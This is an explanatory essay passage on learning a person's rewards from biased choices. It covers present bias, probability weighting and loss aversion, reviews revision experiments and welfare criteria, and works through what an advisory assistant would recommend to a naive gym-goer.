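Suppose the analyst thinks that such statements are right 80 per cent of the time. If the behavioural model allows only random error, the probability that the smoker prefers to abstain rises from 3 to 12 per cent after the statement. After 100 days of the same behaviour, the statement would make almost no difference. If the analyst instead starts out thinking that a temptation of 1.7 is as likely as no temptation, ten days of choices leave the two preferences almost equally likely, and the statement raises the probability of the true one to 79 per cent.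 More days of the same behaviour don't overturn this, because temptation explains them just as well as a liking for cigarettes does.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) offers a general way to combine evidence. Each piece of evidence, such as a demonstration or a comparison between two plans, rules out some reward functions. The analyst keeps those compatible with all the evidence and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss across them. The analyst can also use that loss to judge whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

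Ann and Ben, the two naive gym-goers whose choices are identical, show how this works. Suppose an adviser who wants to maximise a client's undiscounted total knows only that the client is like one of them:

| Plan | Loss if the client is like Ann | Loss if the client is like Ben | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership and exercise | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Buy a membership and go home | 14 | 0 | 14 |
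| Stay at home | 13 | 1 | 13 |

If the adviser has to pick one of these plans, exercising is the safest. It would still be bad for Ben, so an adviser who considers a loss of 4 too high should gather more evidence first, for example by offering the binding appointment.

One kind of evidence in Lazzati and Metelli's framework requires no model of the bias. The analyst assumes only that the person's behaviour falls short of the best plan by at most some fixed amount. For a person with a strong bias, this amount has to be large. Ann's behaviour earns her an average total of about 2 when she could have had 13, so the analyst must allow a shortfall of about 11. Very many reward functions, including Ben's, fit her choices under such a loose limit.

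The method takes the behavioural model as given for other kinds of evidence from choices. If the adviser had assumed that Ann discounts exponentially, with any discount factor, her real rewards would not have been among the candidates, and the calculated worst loss would not apply to her.

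## Which departures count as mistakes and which as preferences

An analyst with the right behavioural model still has to decide how to use it. The woman who values money linearly but weights probabilities by the 1992 function would pay up to $5.53 for a 1 per cent chance of $100. If a shop sells that chance for $4, an assistant that acts on both her rewards and her decision weights will buy it for her. An assistant that acts on her rewards alone values the chance at $1 and won't buy it. Both assistants make the same predictions about her, so her choices can't show which one serves her better.

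Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, study AI systems whose operators owe their users a legal duty of loyalty. They treat this decision as a separate step, in which the designer must assess the user's best interests before making the system loyal to those interests. The 2001 correction of patients' utilities made the decision by assuming expected utility as the standard.

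*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a choice can go wrong. The person may misunderstand the options or their consequences, may fail to pick the option that best serves their aims, or may have the wrong aims. Evidence can establish a misunderstanding and sometimes a failure to pick the best option, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that it could ever establish that someone's aims are wrong. In their example, people who drink too many sugary drinks may have false beliefs about the health risks, and an analyst can test for that. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact will prove them wrong.

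### Probability weighting

The woman knows that her chance of winning is 1 per cent, so she isn't misinformed. The stronger argument that her weights are an error is that they lead her to make plans she won't carry out. Suppose she has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where she can take 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. At the start, planning to take the 3,000 gives her a 25 per cent chance of getting it, and planning to try for the 4,000 gives her a 20 per cent chance. If she works out these overall chances, she prefers to try for the 4,000, like most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants. If she reaches the second stage, she prefers the sure 3,000. She has learnt nothing she hadn't planned for, yet she would have paid beforehand to stop herself from switching, a problem that someone who maximises expected utility never has.

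The philosopher Lara Buchak defends attitudes of this kind in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). On her account, people have beliefs and desires, and they also have a view about how much the worse possibilities should count against the better ones. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse outcome) + r(p) × (u(better outcome) − u(worse outcome))

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth $25 to someone with linear utility. This person believes that the coin is fair and values $100 exactly twice as much as $50, but cares more about avoiding the bad result than about the average. The average is a good guide for someone who will face the same gamble hundreds of times, whereas a patient may choose whether to have an operation only once. Buchak argues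 that taking the best means to one's ends doesn't require any particular r. A defender can answer the two-stage example by saying that the woman should choose a whole plan and keep to it, or accept that binding herself has a price.

For gains, Buchak's formula matches that of the 1992 theory, so an analyst can't tell from a good fit whether the weights are a reasonable attitude or an error. But her defence applies to final outcomes, however someone describes them, while the 1992 weights differ between gains and losses. The woman values a coin flip for $100 at $42.06. If she already holds the $100 and has a 50 per cent chance of losing it, she will pay up to $45.40 to remove the risk, which leaves her with $54.60. The final outcomes and chances are the same in both cases, but no single risk function gives both values.

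Her taste for long shots passes this test. If she holds $100 and has a 99 per cent chance of losing it, she will pay up to $94.51 to insure it. That leaves her with $5.49, almost exactly what she would pay for a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. Buchak allows any risk function that never falls as the probability rises, so an assistant that accepts Buchak's view could buy the $4 ticket. But for the coin flip, it would have no stable attitude to follow.

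### Loss aversion

A person may refuse a bet because they expect a loss to hurt more than it will. That is a false belief about a consequence, so it counts as a misunderstanding. Kermer, Driver-Linn, Wilson and Gilbert reported evidence of this in 2006. Participants predicted that losses in a gambling task would affect them more than equal gains, but when they gambled, the losses affected them less than predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away.

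If losses really hurt more than equal gains please, that pain is a consequence of the choice, and an assistant that ignores it will make the person worse off. Kőszegi and Rabin take this view in their model, which includes feelings of gain and loss in utility. Laboratory experiments with small losses can't show how people feel about losing their savings. Bernheim and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to elicit how much disappointment a person expects, so a test of whether people understand their options could easily miss a mistaken expectation.

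Whether loss aversion is a mistake or a preference affects ordinary advice. Suppose a client with linear values and no probability weighting chooses as if losses counted 2.25 times as much as equal gains (λ = 2.25). The client will refuse a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. If losses turn out to feel only 1.2 times as strong as gains, the assistant should recommend the bet, because it is worth taking for any λ below 1.5.

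Even when the pain of losing is real, the assistant may be able to prevent some of it. For a client whose λ really is 2.25, ten of these flips have a felt value of −375 if the results are reported one at a time. If the client sees only the total, the felt value is +176, because the wins usually cover the losses, leaving a 17 per cent chance of an overall loss. An assistant could therefore respect the client's loss aversion and still accept the bets, provided the client agrees to see only the total.

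### Present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge a present-biased person's welfare from a long-run view. They set β to 1 and keep δ, as if the person were choosing before any of the costs or rewards were immediate. They do this because, in their view, present bias is usually a self-control problem, in which people pursue immediate gratification that they disapprove of at other times.

The case for calling a departure a mistake is strongest when the person is naive about their present bias. A naive person who puts off a form every day never completes it. Yet even with their present bias, they would rather do it now than delay it by two days or more, or never do it. Their mistake is believing that they will do it tomorrow, and an assistant can correct that belief without deciding whether the present bias itself is reasonable.

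The long-run view is harder to justify when the person foresees everything and still gives the present extra weight. Adopting it then means favouring the self who plans over the self who acts, which needs a reason. Distance may help a person think calmly, but it may also make them forget how unpleasant the work is. Someone who agrees in February to do seven hours of work on 1 April doesn't have to do any of it until then. The person would approve of the plan on most dates and object on only one, but counting dates assumes that the self who does the work should have no more say than any of the selves who look on.

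### Keeping only the comparisons that always hold

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options without deciding which of a person's conflicting choices is the mistake. The analyst compares the person's choices across situations that differ only in ways that shouldn't affect welfare, such as how the options are described or when the person decides. One option ranks above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Where the choices conflict, the analyst leaves the two options unranked.

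The person with a k of 1 per day, who takes $100 over $110 a day later when the $100 is close but waits when it is far off, shows what this leaves undecided. Neither option ranks above the other, because the person sometimes picks each. If we change the smaller amount and keep the $110, the result is:

| Smaller, earlier amount | What the person does | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Below $55 | always waits | $110 is better |
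| Between $55 and $110 | waits only if the choice is far enough ahead | undecided |
| Above $110 | never waits | the earlier amount is better |

With a β of 0.88 and a δ of 1, the undecided range would shrink to between $96.80 and $110. An adviser can therefore use the criterion to give clear advice about people with mild present bias, but it is little help with people with strong present bias, whom the adviser would most want to help.

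An analyst can settle more comparisons by discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding. If a person took $100 instead of waiting for $110 only because they misread the later date, that choice no longer counts against waiting. Bernheim and colleagues stress that a test for misunderstanding can justify leaving a choice out but can't show that the remaining choices are sound, since they may have faults the test doesn't cover. They consider it worse to discard a sound choice than to keep a faulty one, because other tests may still reveal the fault.

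### Letting people revise their choices

Another approach is to show people their own inconsistencies and ask what they want to do about them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball did this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020) with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them returned for a second session.

The researchers broke expected utility down into simple principles, most of which say that two descriptions of the same choice should get the same answer. For example, a student might choose between two investments shown as two-stage lotteries, then between the same investments shown as single lotteries with the same overall chances. If the answers differed, the student saw both and could change one, both or neither. The students also saw some pairs of answers that already agreed, to check whether the question itself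 prompted changes.

The students who attended both sessions revised 46.0 per cent of their inconsistent pairs of choices to make them agree, but changed only 1.9 per cent of the pairs that already agreed. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies they committed fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent overall, and from 26.1 to 8.9 per cent for the two-stage lotteries. When they kept an inconsistency, the most common reason they gave (56.8 per cent) was that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices.

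One principle gained no support: that a choice at age 50 should be the same whether or not the person gave up a safe investment earlier to get there. Students violated it 13.9 per cent of the time at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Some of them may care about the safe return they gave up, which would make it a reference point that survives reflection. But Benjamin and colleagues tested a simple model of this, which predicted that people would take more risk after giving up the safe return, and found that roughly as many students took less risk as took more.

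These results are only indirect evidence about prospect theory. The lotteries used chances of 25 and 50 per cent, so they couldn't test whether people overweight rare outcomes, and Benjamin and colleagues suggest studying loss aversion and probability weighting in later work. The students may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, because they read on screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. The researchers now recommend writing "and".

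Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used real incentives. Participants first said which of six principles they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries, and then could revise anything that conflicted. Sixty per cent selected all six principles, and the percentages in the online appendix correspond to a sample of 110.

Benjamin and colleagues summarise the revision rates from a 2020 draft of that study. When a choice conflicted with a principle the participant had selected, participants changed only the choice 47 per cent of the time, dropped only the principle 13 per cent of the time, did both 3 per cent of the time and changed neither 37 per cent of the time. For the independence axiom, the part of expected utility that probability weighting violates, they changed the choice and kept the principle only 34 per cent of the time.

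A principle can seem more attractive in the abstract than in a particular case. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave participants an argument for the independence axiom and one against it, and they rated the one against it as more convincing. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both main experimental approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". The revision rates therefore probably overstate how many people would correct themselves unprompted. The rates are still good evidence that people regard many of their inconsistencies as mistakes, because people so rarely changed answers that already agreed.

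### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of finding faulty choices without asking people to revise them, so their work provides no revision rate. The main experiment had 999 participants, and the experiments together had more than 4,000. In a typical problem, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30, with the sure amount $1 above or below the gamble's average payoff. Someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount half the time, but participants took it about three quarters of the time. As in Kahneman and Tversky's problem with 3,000 and 4,000 pounds, they were less cautious when the researchers divided the chance of winning each amount by five.

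The three tests gave different verdicts on this caution:

| Test | Finding | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person state the chances and prizes correctly? | 75% took the sure amount when they could, 67% when they made an error | caution is not a misunderstanding |
| Is the person confident in the choice? | 78% took the safer option when confidence was 50 or more out of 100, 43% when it was lower | taking the risk is the mistake |
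| Does the same pattern appear in similar problems without risk, where it is an error? | 76% took the sure amount with risk, 64% without | caution is the mistake |

Bernheim and colleagues then found faults in all three. The test of understanding missed about a quarter of the errors in the riskless problems, where there was a right answer. To examine the confidence test, they asked 600 other people why they were not fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the option they picked was risky. Only 22 per cent of the risky choices had a top-rated reason suggesting that the person thought they could have chosen better. Enke, Graeber and Oprea had relied partly on low confidence to conclude that hyperbolic discounting of money is a mistake, so that conclusion now needs other support.

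Choices in the risky and riskless problems matched less closely when the researchers reminded another 300 people that the riskless problems involved no risk. In the riskless problems, the share taking the sure amount fell from 64 to 56 per cent, while choices in the risky problems hardly changed. Many participants had apparently mistaken the riskless problems for gambles, the same mistake critics had said people made with Oprea's mirrors.

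Caution over small sums may still be a mistake rather than a preference, because the tests may be too weak to detect it. But an assistant needs evidence that a client has misunderstood something before it overrides the client's caution, and these tests don't yet provide it.

### What an assistant would do for the gym-goer

Ann, the naive gym-goer, wants to buy a membership and exercise but prefers to go home once she reaches the door. An assistant that knew her rewards exactly would still act differently depending on which view of her discounting it adopted:

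| View | Before Ann buys | At the gym door |
|---|---|---|
| Her wishes at each moment count | buy the membership | help her go home |
| Only false beliefs need correcting | warn her that she will go home, and offer a binding appointment | let her go home unless she has bound herself |
| The long-run view is right | sign her up and bind her to exercising | hold her to it |
| Only rankings that always hold count | sign her up only with a binding appointment | no recommendation |

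If the assistant follows Ann's wishes at each moment, she pays a fee of 1 and doesn't exercise, which is the worst result. Correcting her belief is enough to prevent this, because once she knows that she would go home, she will buy only if the assistant can arrange a binding appointment.

Under the long-run view, the plan is the same but the assistant has more authority. Without discounting, exercising once Ann is at the gym is worth 14 more than going home, so the assistant would impose a forfeit even if she were fully informed and refused one.

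Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks paying the fee and exercising above staying at home, because that is what Ann would choose at the start or at any earlier time. It ranks staying at home above paying the fee and not exercising. But it can't rank exercising against going home once she has paid, because her choice at the door conflicts with the one she would make a step earlier.

The assistant could instead show Ann both choices and ask which one she stands by, as Benjamin and colleagues did with their students. But it would have to decide when to ask. She would probably stand by the exercise at home and might stand by leaving at the door, so her answer would again depend on whether the planning self or the acting self was asked. The assistant could ask on both occasions and again the day after, when Ann no longer has the effort ahead of her or a plan to defend.

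Under the long-run view, Ben and Ann should get opposite advice, even though their choices look identical. An assistant that adopts this view should therefore first offer each of them a binding appointment to tell them apart.
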